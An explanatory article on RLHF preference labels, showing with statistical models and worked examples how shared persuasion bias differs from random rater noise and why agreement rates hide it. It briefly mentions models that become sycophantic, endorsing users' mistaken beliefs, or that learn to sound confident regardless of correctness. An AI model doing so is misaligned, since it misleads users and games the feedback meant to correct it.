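# Distinguishing systematic persuasion bias from random noise in preference labels

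## What a preference label records and how it can be wrong

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a human rater judged better. Language models learn what counts as a good answer partly from these labels, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Some preference labels are wrong. A rater might skim both answers and accidentally pick the worse one, when on another day they would have picked the better one. Errors like this, which favor no particular kind of answer, are random label noise. A rater may also pick a worse answer because it seems right, and other raters will probably make the same mistake. The answer may have a confident tone, read fluently, run long or cite what looks like evidence. These features make up an answer's convincingness. Persuasion bias is a shared tendency to prefer the more convincing answer beyond what its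 quality warrants. Quality means how good an answer is by the standard the developer asked the rater to apply, which for factual questions is mainly correctness.

### From two answers to a trained model

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes RLHF in three stages. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on a curated set of prompts and responses. Next, raters compare pairs of answers, and the developers use the labels to train a separate reward model that scores individual answers. Finally, the developers train the language model (the policy) to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes both this training and best-of-N selection, a simpler use of the scores in which the policy drafts N answers and the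 user gets the one with the highest score. A larger N or a weaker penalty means more optimization pressure.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that developers have people judge answers rather than write them because judging is easier, faster and cheaper. But the resulting label records little. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some early work let raters indicate how much they preferred one answer on an eight-point scale, then reduced the result to a binary choice for the reward model, which removed any record of the rater's doubts. The preferred answer also need not be good, since the rater only judged it better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call the label a "situated record of comparative judgment" and deny that it measures quality directly.

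### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns every answer a hidden score r, and the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, answer 1 has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 4 to 98%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances. The score difference is the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that answer 1 wins and the chance that it loses.

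Developers fit the reward model by finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. In Lambert's derivation, they do this by minimizing the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the labels. A pair adds little to this average if the reward model already ranks it as the rater did, and a lot if the model ranks it the other way. The formula doesn't take into account whether a label is correct, so a mistaken label affects the scores in the same way as a correct one.

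The formula also allows raters to sometimes pick the answer with the lower score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) classifies Bradley–Terry as a random utility model, in which each answer's score receives a random shock at the moment of comparison and the rater picks the answer with the higher total. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly logistic. Because the shocks occur anew with each comparison, the same rater may label the same pair differently the next day.

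### Splitting the score

The score r lumps together everything that makes raters pick an answer. To tell correctness from persuasion, one has to split it. For rater i:

log-odds of preferring answer 1 = a × (q₁ − q₂) + b × (c₁ − c₂) + uᵢ

Here q is quality and c is convincingness. The coefficient a measures how strongly quality affects the choice. The coefficient b, the persuasion bias, measures how strongly convincingness affects it when quality is equal. The term uᵢ is the rater's own leaning on that pair, and it averages to zero across raters. A leaning that all raters share needs a shared term, as convincingness does. Noise is the randomness that remains in the choice after these terms have set the odds.

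Bradley–Terry fixes the size of the random shocks, so noise has no coefficient of its own. Instead, a distracted rater has a smaller a and a smaller b, and their choices are closer to 50–50 on every comparison. Doubling the size of the shocks halves both coefficients but leaves the ratio b/a unchanged. This ratio is useful because it measures how many units of quality one unit of convincingness can offset.

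Other researchers have arrived at similar models. The simulations in *ABC-Align* (2026) add a random term to the true difference in scores to imitate noisy raters, and use a separate teacher with no added noise whose scoring direction the experimenters tilted by a set amount. Arena, which ranks language models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers, adds terms for style to its Bradley–Terry regression. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, fitted a related model to real labels, in which four raters judged 500 items on whether one sentence follows from another. They split the log-odds of an error into parts for the item, the rater and the occasion, which had standard deviations of 0.74, 0.30 and 0.22. So the errors were not purely random, and they varied more between items than between raters. However, the study counted a label as an error when it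 differed from the consensus, so a mistake that most raters made would have counted as correct.

### One wrong label, two explanations

In a hypothetical example, two raters compare two answers to a factual question. One answer is correct but hedged, full of "probably" and "it may be", and the other is wrong but confident. Quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and convincingness is 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hedged one. The example omits the individual term. Both raters pick the wrong answer.

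The careless rater has a = 0.82 and b = 0, so quality has only a weak effect on this rater's choices and tone has none. The log-odds of choosing the correct answer are 0.82, so the rater gives the wrong label 31% of the time.

The persuaded rater has a = 2 and b = 2.4. This rater reads closely and would choose the correct answer 88% of the time if both answers sounded alike. But the wrong answer sounds more confident, which lowers the log-odds of choosing the correct one to 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, so the rater chooses the wrong answer 60% of the time.

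The two labels are identical. Someone who knew all four coefficients and thought either rater equally likely beforehand could take the wrong label as slight evidence for the persuaded rater, putting the probability that it came from that rater at 66%. But nobody knows the coefficients beforehand, so they have to be estimated from many labels, including some for the mirror image of the pair, in which the correct answer is the confident one.

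| Pairs | Careless rater: share wrong | Persuaded rater: share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and hedged against wrong and confident | 31% | 60% |
| Correct and confident against wrong and hedged | 31% | 1% |
| Half of each | 31% | 31% |

On the even mix, the two raters are equally accurate, so an overall error rate would not distinguish them. But over twenty pairs of each sort, the careless rater makes about six mistakes in each batch, while the persuaded rater makes about twelve in one and usually none in the other.

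Without the mirrored pairs, even a large dataset can't separate bias from noise. If the correct answer is always the hedged one, we can estimate only the difference a − b from the labels, and a careless rater with a = 0.5 and b = 0 is indistinguishable from a persuaded one with a = 2 and b = 1.5. Measuring how often raters agree doesn't solve this, because raters who share a bias agree on the wrong answer.

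The coefficients are invented, but the situation is common. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models answer questions, found that 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive a model's answers sounded and found that assertiveness biased raters' judgments of whether the answers were factual.

Shapira and colleagues, who study sycophancy (a model's habit of endorsing a user's mistaken belief), define rater bias a little differently, as the average log-odds of preferring an answer that agrees with the mistake to one that corrects it. This is a net figure, and in the worked example it corresponds to +0.4, the amount by which tone outweighs quality. If b fell to 1.5, the net figure would turn negative because raters would prefer the higher-quality answer in most comparisons, but a substantial persuasion bias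 would remain.

### Where each error comes from

The example need not be a contrast between lazy raters and gullible ones, because inattention may also produce persuasion bias. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models carelessness as pure noise, in which the rater sometimes follows the ideal preference probability and at other times assigns the label at random. Tired people may not choose at random, however. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters who lack the energy or motivation to examine an answer's content may fall back on a rule of thumb that longer is better. If so, fatigue lowers a and raises b at once. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise traces simple mistakes to limited time, attention or care, and adds that raters' mistakes can correlate.

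Whatever their cause, errors produce bias rather than noise when they tend in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work this out for the effects of stress on raters. Independent disturbances centered on zero act like extra noise and average out as labels are added. But if working conditions shift the probability of a certain choice by 15 percentage points in a fifth of the labels, the pool shifts by 3 points, however many labels the developer buys. This can happen even if the raters don't influence one another, as long as they lean the same way. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has yet shown that stress does this to preference labels, but the arithmetic holds for any shared leaning, including one toward confident prose.

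### Disagreement without error

Raters can also disagree because they want different things. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives two replies about the French capital. One is the single word "Paris", and the other adds a date and the Eiffel Tower. The rater in the example prefers the longer reply, but another rater who wanted only the fact could choose the shorter one without making a mistake.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for unwanted variation that obscures a true label, such as variation caused by lapses of attention or unclear guidelines. It treats disagreement from raters' beliefs and experience as signal worth keeping. Chew and colleagues model the same idea by giving each rater a personal true label, made up of a shared part and a stable personal deviation. In the label model above, that deviation is part of uᵢ.

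Perhaps most disagreement is of this legitimate sort. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Treating all the disagreement as noise would therefore overstate the noise severalfold. Pooling the labels also makes legitimate disagreement hard to tell from noise. If half the raters want brevity and half want detail, the total looks as though everyone had chosen at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of rater types from finite data, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary.

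One way to tell a slip from a considered view is to ask the rater again. In the dataset that Chew and colleagues used, raters reviewed their own labels and explanations two months later, without knowing whose they were, and any label they rejected counted as an error. This catches noise but may well miss persuasion bias, because a confident wrong answer can convince the same person twice. Separating persuasion bias from legitimate disagreement requires a standard outside the rater, such as the correct answer to a factual question. Two raters can legitimately disagree about how long an answer should be and still both be wrong about a date in it.

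### When confidence deserves some weight

That outside standard includes the rater's instructions. If the developer asked for the clearer or more useful answer, clarity is part of quality, so it moves from c to q and b is smaller for the same labels. If the developer asked only which answer is correct, the influence of clear prose counts as error. Anyone who wants to estimate b should therefore read the instructions first, but this is often impossible because, as Lambert points out, labs normally don't release them. A rare public example is the 2022 instructions for OpenAI's InstructGPT, which told raters to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness together.

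Confidence can also be evidence that an answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence*, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. Suppose a rater who cannot check the content sees one answer of each kind, knows that exactly one is correct, and always picks the unhedged one. If those rates carry over to the pair, the rater will be right about 73% of the time. This policy is sensible, but it still produces a positive b because every mistake favors the confident answer. Persuasion bias is a property of the labels, so it can arise even when the rater chooses sensibly.

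The cue deserves more weight when hedges track errors more closely. In a human study in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants accepted or rejected moves in a puzzle after reading messages about them. With descriptive messages, they accepted 57.1% of the wrong moves. When the experimenters, who knew which moves were wrong, placed hedges accordingly, that fell to 36.4%, while acceptance of correct moves fell only from 78.6% to 73.7%. Hedges that followed the model's own uncertainty, at about the same frequency, helped much less. Participants then accepted 50.2% of the wrong moves and only 60.1% of the correct ones. The 73% in the calculation above also depends on how well hedges track errors, and it describes only one pool of answers. If a policy learns to sound confident about everything, the cue stops being informative, but raters still rely on it.

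## What agreement between raters shows and what it hides

The cheapest way to check preference labels without gold labels is to give the same pairs of answers to two raters and measure how often they choose the same answer, which is called the agreement rate. Random noise lowers this rate, so a low rate can be a sign of noisy labels. A high rate does not show that the labels are correct, because raters misled by the same convincing answer also agree.

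### Measuring agreement

Raters who ignored the answers and tossed coins would still agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement rate pₒ with pₑ, the rate that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs and agree on 68, and each picks the first answer 50 times. If their picks were independent, they would both pick the first answer on 25% of pairs and both pick the second on 25%, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.36, which means their agreement is 36% of the way from chance to perfect.

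Krippendorff's alpha is based on disagreement instead. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the pairs. Alpha works with missing labels, ordered scales and any number of raters. When raters also record how much better one answer is, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size.

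Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, if nearly all the labels fall into one category. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked annotations that were almost all correct. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and if the experts marked about 96% of the items correct, two people doing that at random would already agree 92% of the time. Gwet's AC1 instead estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of labels in one of the two categories. This estimate shrinks as one category becomes more common, and on the same numbers AC1 is about 0.92.

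The choice of agreement measure matters little for preference pairs. If the developer shuffles the order of the answers, "first" and "second" each win about half the time, and all three measures come out close to 2pₒ − 1. None of them corrects for a shared bias, because they remove only the agreement that raters would reach without looking at the answers. Persuaded raters agree because the answers lead them to the same mistake.

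### How often raters agree

Two people who judge the same pair of responses usually agree between 60% and 80% of the time. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons. The researchers agreed with each other about as often, at 73% on a subset. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient raters on the easiest. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group.

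Anthropic reported a lower figure in the same period. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the HH-RLHF dataset, its researchers agreed with its raters on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. They suspected that the sample was unlucky. They had also let raters apply their own idea of "helpful" and had not selected raters for agreement.

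Recent figures vary just as widely. *TaP* (2025) found that people agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs, with ties allowed. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which tests emotional intelligence in conversation, the three pairs of raters agreed 49%, 61% and 63% of the time, and the lowest rate is no better than chance.

Agreement depends partly on the question raters are asked. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared a single overall preference with separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. Agreement was 61.65% on the overall preference, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. So part of the disagreement on the overall preference probably came from raters weighing helpfulness and safety differently, rather than from carelessness or persuasion.

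Agreement also depends on how developers filter the labels after collecting them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) started with a weighted kappa of 0.489. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for a larger dataset after similar filtering, and credits this partly to strict recruitment and quality control.

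Filtering of this kind raises agreement whether or not it raises accuracy. If five raters each tossed a coin to choose between two answers, at least three would always choose the same answer, so a developer who kept the three most similar labels would get an agreement rate of 100%. Real raters don't choose at random, and removing outliers surely removes some mistakes. But kappa after filtering mostly reflects the filter, and the figure of 0.489 is more informative about the raters.

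### Two datasets with the same agreement rate

Suppose that each rater is right about a pair with probability q, and that one rater's mistake on the pair makes nobody else's more likely. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = q² + (1 − q)²

The agreement rate is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% when q = 0.8 and 0.04 + 0.64 = 68% when q = 0.2, so raters who are right 20% of the time agree as often as raters who are right 80% of the time.

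In a hypothetical dataset A, q is 0.8 on every pair. In a second hypothetical dataset, B, q is 0.8 on three quarters of the pairs and 0.2 on the rest, where the wrong answer is more convincing. The label model from the previous section gives B's values of q when a = 1.39 and b = 2.77, if the two answers are equally convincing in the first group of pairs and the wrong one is one unit more convincing in the second.

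| | Dataset A | Dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 68% | 68% |
| One rater is right | 80% | 65% |
| Majority of three is right | 90% | 70% |
| Majority of five is right | 94% | 72% |
| Majority of unlimited raters is right | 100% | 75% |
| Unanimous votes of five that are wrong | 0.1% | 25% |

Extra raters nearly eliminate the errors in A, but in B they help only on the three quarters of pairs where most people choose correctly. On the other quarter, they make errors more likely. A single rater has a 20% chance of getting such a pair right, and a majority of five has a 6% chance.

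No statistic computed from the votes alone can distinguish the two datasets. A pair with q = 0.2 produces the same mix of votes as a pair with q = 0.8, but in favor of the other answer, and telling them apart requires knowing which answer is correct. Four-to-one splits are as common in A as in B, and so are unanimous votes, so kappa is 0.36 in both. Keeping only the unanimous pairs makes A's labels almost all correct but leaves a quarter of B's wrong.

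Some real mistakes look like B's. Anthropic told its HH-RLHF raters that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts, and the raters often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. A dead link looks like evidence to raters who don't click on it, and if two raters both reward one, the agreement rate goes up.

The same formula shows that an agreement rate reveals little about accuracy. If Anthropic's researchers and raters were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 63% agreement would mean both groups were right about 75% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the raters were right 63% of the time. If both groups tended to prefer responses with dead links, both could be less accurate than these estimates.

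In OpenAI's summarization data, replacing one rater's label with the most common label from three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent errors would produce almost the same increase. If single raters agree with each other and with the researchers 72% of the time, the formula implies that each rater and researcher is correct 83% of the time, and that a majority of three should agree with a researcher 78% of the time. So voting removed some noise from the raters' labels. But the predicted agreement would also be 78% in a dataset like B if the researchers shared the raters' bias, because the majority would then move toward the researchers' mistakes as well as their correct judgments.

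The same team's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) urges caution about this figure. Discussion can reveal something one person overlooked, but it also means the judgments are no longer independent, and a persuasive colleague can win over the others even when wrong.

Agreement between language models calls for similar caution, because it can come from shared blind spots as well as from accurate judgment. In *TaP*, models that judged the same pairs agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people.

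### What more raters can average out

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, split the error of an averaged judgment into three parts. They studied people who estimated what share of a group would find a comment toxic, but the formula applies to any average of k judgments whose errors are equally variable and equally correlated:

expected squared error = μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

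The bias μ is the average error that raters from this population make on the item. V is the variance of individual raters' errors around that average, and γ is the correlation between two raters' errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows, but the middle term remains because correlated errors don't cancel out.

With invented values of μ = 0.1, V = 0.04 and γ = 0.25, the expected squared error is 0.05 for one rater and 0.026 for five. With a hundred raters it is still just above 0.02, the sum of the first two terms. If the bias and the correlation were both zero, the error would be 0.008 for five raters and 0.0004 for a hundred.

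The human estimates in this study were much like the first case. Their error fell quickly as the first few people were added and then leveled off. The participants also tended to err in the same direction, underestimating how many members of the group would object to a comment.

A shared mistake can count as bias or as correlation, depending on which pairs are analyzed together. Among dataset B's persuasive pairs, the raters are biased toward the wrong answer. Across all of B, two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.30, because both tend to fail on the same quarter of the pairs. In A the correlation is zero. Calculating this correlation requires gold labels to identify which labels are errors.

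*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average of m raters' labels is an unbiased estimate of the share of the population that prefers an answer, with a variance proportional to 1/m. This share is the right target for a developer who wants to know what people like. On B's persuasive pairs, however, the estimate converges on 80% support for the wrong answer as more raters are added.

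*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) illustrates how much individual noise averaging can remove. In it, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 answers from AI assistants, with about five ratings per answer. Alpha was 0.320 between one crowdworker and the average of the others, and 0.583 between OpenAI's o3 model and the human average. A model can agree with a crowd's average rating more closely than a typical member does because it doesn't share that member's quirks and lapses, but that average can still be wrong. When the researchers reviewed disagreements between o3 and the crowd, they tended to side with o3 and suggested that the crowdworkers may have lacked knowledge or time.

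Correlation between raters also makes a group less informative than the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula from survey statistics, in which the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The formula assumes raters are grouped in clusters, such as vendors, where n is the number of raters in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. If 1,000 raters work in clusters of 200 and ρ is 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured ρ for preference labels, so the 48 is only an example.

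Their example of a shared shift is stress on raters. They suggest that people who spend long periods on distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. If so, the preference should strengthen with exposure, and labels should drift within work sessions or when a vendor's policies change. Labels that stay stable, after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions, would count against the idea. The idea is untested, and most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation rather than preference labeling.

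### Asking the same rater again

Besides catching slips, repeating a pair with the same rater helps to show whether raters who disagree are unsure or firmly want different things. Suppose rater i chooses answer 1 with probability pᵢ whenever the pair comes up. Averaged over raters,

agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance of pᵢ

If all raters have the same pᵢ, they agree with themselves as often as they agree with each other, and all disagreement is random variation from one occasion to the next. If half always prefer the short answer and half always prefer the long one, they agree with themselves every time and with a random other rater half the time. The gap between the two rates therefore measures stable differences between people, the uᵢ in the label model. A shared bias moves everyone's pᵢ in the same direction and can leave the gap unchanged. In both datasets A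 and B, raters would agree with themselves 68% of the time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their own earlier choices. People compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten of them judged the same pairs again after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, which is coincidentally also 68%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, but this difference could be due to chance. With 75 repeats, the overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%. Still, if people reverse or abandon about a third of their choices within days, a good part of the disagreement between raters in other studies may also be instability. The tasks differ, though, so one can't simply subtract one study's rate from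 another's.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when raters who contradict themselves are discarded. They used two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people give scores from 0 to 100 rather than choosing between answers. When the same person had scored near-identical items, they counted a difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. They found that 19.9% of the matched items in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person gave an exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0.

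In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is directional and not symmetric noise around a common average.

The flips are real, but the rating scale may partly explain their direction. Someone who picks numbers at random from 0 to 100 averages 50. If careful raters put most of these prompts above 50, careless ones will pull the average down even if they aren't lenient. A rater who gives nearly everything a 95 is also unlikely to be inconsistent by 15 points. With pairwise labels, by contrast, purely random choices between two shuffled answers push the vote toward 50–50 without favoring either answer. The study also has no gold labels, so it can't establish whether filtering improves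 the verdicts, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model. OpenAI's summarization team had tried excluding raters with lower agreement rates and found that it didn't help.

The more important limit for persuasion, which Ghafouri and colleagues describe, is that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency check, even if the developer meant something else. A rater who always trusts a confident tone will also pass. Filtering by consistency could raise the share of persuaded raters if following a rule of thumb produces steadier choices than trying to weigh the content.

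### Choices that raters do not recognize

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone replaces their choice. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed the answer they had chosen and asked them to justify it. On four of these pages, Wu secretly substituted the rejected answer and told participants they had selected it as the better one. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for the failure to notice such a swap.

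Each of the 50 participants had four swaps. They objected to 18 of the 200, so 91% went undetected, and 39 people missed all four. The 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% treats the swaps as independent. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because each person contributed four, but the effect is far too large to be due to chance.

In 42 cases, the participants' justifications drew on the swapped-in answer. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, for its "specific and accurate information". In 69 cases, the justifications still fitted the original choice, so these participants remembered something of what they had read but did not report a problem. The other 71 were too vague to match to either answer.

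The experiment shows that many people can defend either answer after choosing one, so a written justification is weak evidence that a rater weighed the two carefully. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for instance, required a sentence or two of justification with every label. The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because participants had made their choices before the swap and Wu did not ask them to judge the pairs again. The page also showed only one answer, while professional labeling tools often keep both in view.

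Raters were persuaded by the page's claim about their own choice. The swaps favored whichever answer the person had rejected, so they don't test whether confident or fluent answers win more often than they should.

Wu's participants also matched the original HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, below the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and raters. Wu infers from the 63% that 10–15% of the labels are noise, but the formula above gives about 25% if both groups are equally accurate and make independent errors. Neither noise estimate would include errors that the two groups share.

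### Why raters disagree

The evidence that most disagreement isn't carelessness comes largely from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 mentioned earlier. Each pair has labels from four raters in MultiPref and from three to five in HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues counted the pairs on which raters favored different answers, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences. The pairs they counted made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

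The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting accounted for 20% and 32%, and prompts that allowed more than one reading for 20% and 22%. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. Three of the researchers checked the categories by coding the same 50 new examples from each dataset. Their kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 suggest that the causes are real but the percentages are approximate.

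Much of the disagreement therefore reflects taste rather than chance, but raters may still share a taste for length. Their preferences can vary widely even when the average favors longer answers, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work found that raters do favor longer answers in aggregate. The variation between raters belongs to uᵢ, while the average preference is part of b if length makes an answer more convincing without making it better.

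The 14% and 24% for errors also need careful interpretation. They cover pairs on which raters disagreed because some missed an error or thought it less serious than others did. Earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues found that raters' scores for correctness almost perfectly matched their scores for overall quality. Correctness may determine what raters like, but raters may also judge an answer correct because they like it or because it sounds assertive, as in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*.

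A study of why raters disagree samples only their disagreements, so it misses the errors on which they all agree. If four raters labeled each pair in dataset B, as in MultiPref, all four would choose the wrong answer on 41% of the persuasive pairs. Those pairs would enter the training data with unanimous but wrong labels.

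## Checking labels against known answers

When raters all give the same wrong label, a developer can detect the error only by comparing the label with the correct answer. With gold labels for a few hundred pairs, the developer can measure how often raters are wrong and whether their mistakes favor the more convincing answer. These gold labels can later help correct a much larger set of cheap labels.

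### The gold-label test

The test has five steps.

1. Collect questions with gold labels, and pair a correct answer to each question with a wrong one.
2. Ask a separate group of people which answer in each pair is more convincing. They should judge tone, fluency, length and apparent evidence, without knowing which answer is correct. The raters can't do this themselves, because someone who has just chosen an answer will probably also call it convincing.
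3. Assemble equal numbers of pairs in which the wrong answer is the more convincing and pairs in which the right answer is.
4. Mix these pairs into the raters' ordinary work, with the usual instructions and time limits.
5. Compare the error rates on the two kinds of pairs.

Noise alone predicts equal error rates, while persuasion bias predicts more errors where the wrong answer is the more convincing.

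Suppose a developer tests 200 pairs of each kind and collects one label per pair.

| | Wrong answer more convincing | Right answer more convincing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong labels | 70 | 30 |
| Error rate | 35% | 15% |

The difference is 20 percentage points. Its standard error is √(0.35 × 0.65/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) = 0.042, which gives a 95% interval of about 12 to 28 points. If the true error rate were 25% on both kinds of pairs, a difference this large would occur about four times in a million.

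The label model turns the two error rates into coefficients. Let the right answer be one unit better in quality, and the more convincing answer one unit more convincing. The log-odds of choosing the right answer are then a + b when it is the more convincing one and a − b when it isn't:

a + b = ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73

a − b = ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62

The baseline log-odds of being right, a, is 1.18, and the effect of style, b, is 0.56 (95% interval roughly 0.3 to 0.8). The ratio b/a is 0.47, so being more convincing makes up for nearly half the disadvantage of being wrong.

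Raters are wrong on 25% of all pairs with the bias, compared with 23.6% if b were zero. The difference is small because style prevents almost as many errors on one half of the pairs as it causes on the other.

The interval assumes that the 400 labels are independent. If they came from five raters each labeling the same 80 pairs, errors on the same pair would tend to occur together. If those errors had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would widen to about 8 to 32 points. Small biases also take a lot of data to detect. For a gap of 5 points around the same average, the developer would need nearly 600 independent pairs of each kind before the interval excluded zero.

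### When the two kinds of pairs differ in difficulty

The test can also show a bias that isn't there. Suppose raters ignore style, but some questions are easy. The people who judge convincingness in step 2 can tell which answer is right on the easy questions, and they may call it more convincing because it is right. Easy pairs then end up in one group and hard pairs in the other, so the error rates differ even without any persuasion.

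People may also lean toward the wrong answer before they read any argument for it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. When the system gave an answer with no explanation or sources, participants agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its correct ones. Such answers have almost no style that could account for the difference. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study got right.

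The solution is to hold the question fixed and vary the presentation, as Kim and colleagues did with explanations. Adding an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. So explanations made wrong answers more persuasive too, though the increase was larger for correct answers.

Links to sources had a different effect, raising agreement with correct bare answers to 73.4% and lowering agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. The links were real and mostly accurate, so people who did click could find out that the system was wrong. This is a reason to be careful in step 2 about what counts as merely apparent evidence.

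### Why attention checks miss persuasion

Many labeling projects include items with known answers, but most of these are attention checks, which test whether the rater is reading at all. *Play Favorites* (2025), which studies whether language models favor their own answers when grading, checked its human raters with deliberately bad answers. Some belonged to a different prompt, some had the words of each sentence in reverse order, and others were missing up to a third of their characters. The researchers removed raters who failed repeatedly, and average accuracy on the checks in the final data was over 97%. The raters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* also passed 97% of their attention checks, but assertive wording still swayed them.

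A scrambled answer is both wrong and unconvincing, so persuasion bias helps a rater reject it. Take the two raters from the first worked example, who were each wrong on 31% of an even mix of pairs, and suppose a scrambled answer is one unit worse in both quality and convincingness. The persuaded rater (a = 2, b = 2.4) passes this check 99% of the time, and the careless rater (a = 0.82, b = 0) passes it 69% of the time. If the developer requires at least eight correct out of ten, the careless rater fails 63% of the time and the persuaded rater almost never fails. This screening removes noise but not bias, so a larger share of the remaining errors is systematic.

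Another kind of check, the attention check, requires raters to select a particular option to show that they have read the text. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used these checks in a study of TikTok comments about immigration. One rater passed but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the others on whether a comment was negative, so the researchers excluded that rater too. The attention checks had missed this problem, and neither they nor the agreement scores would reveal a bias that all the raters shared.

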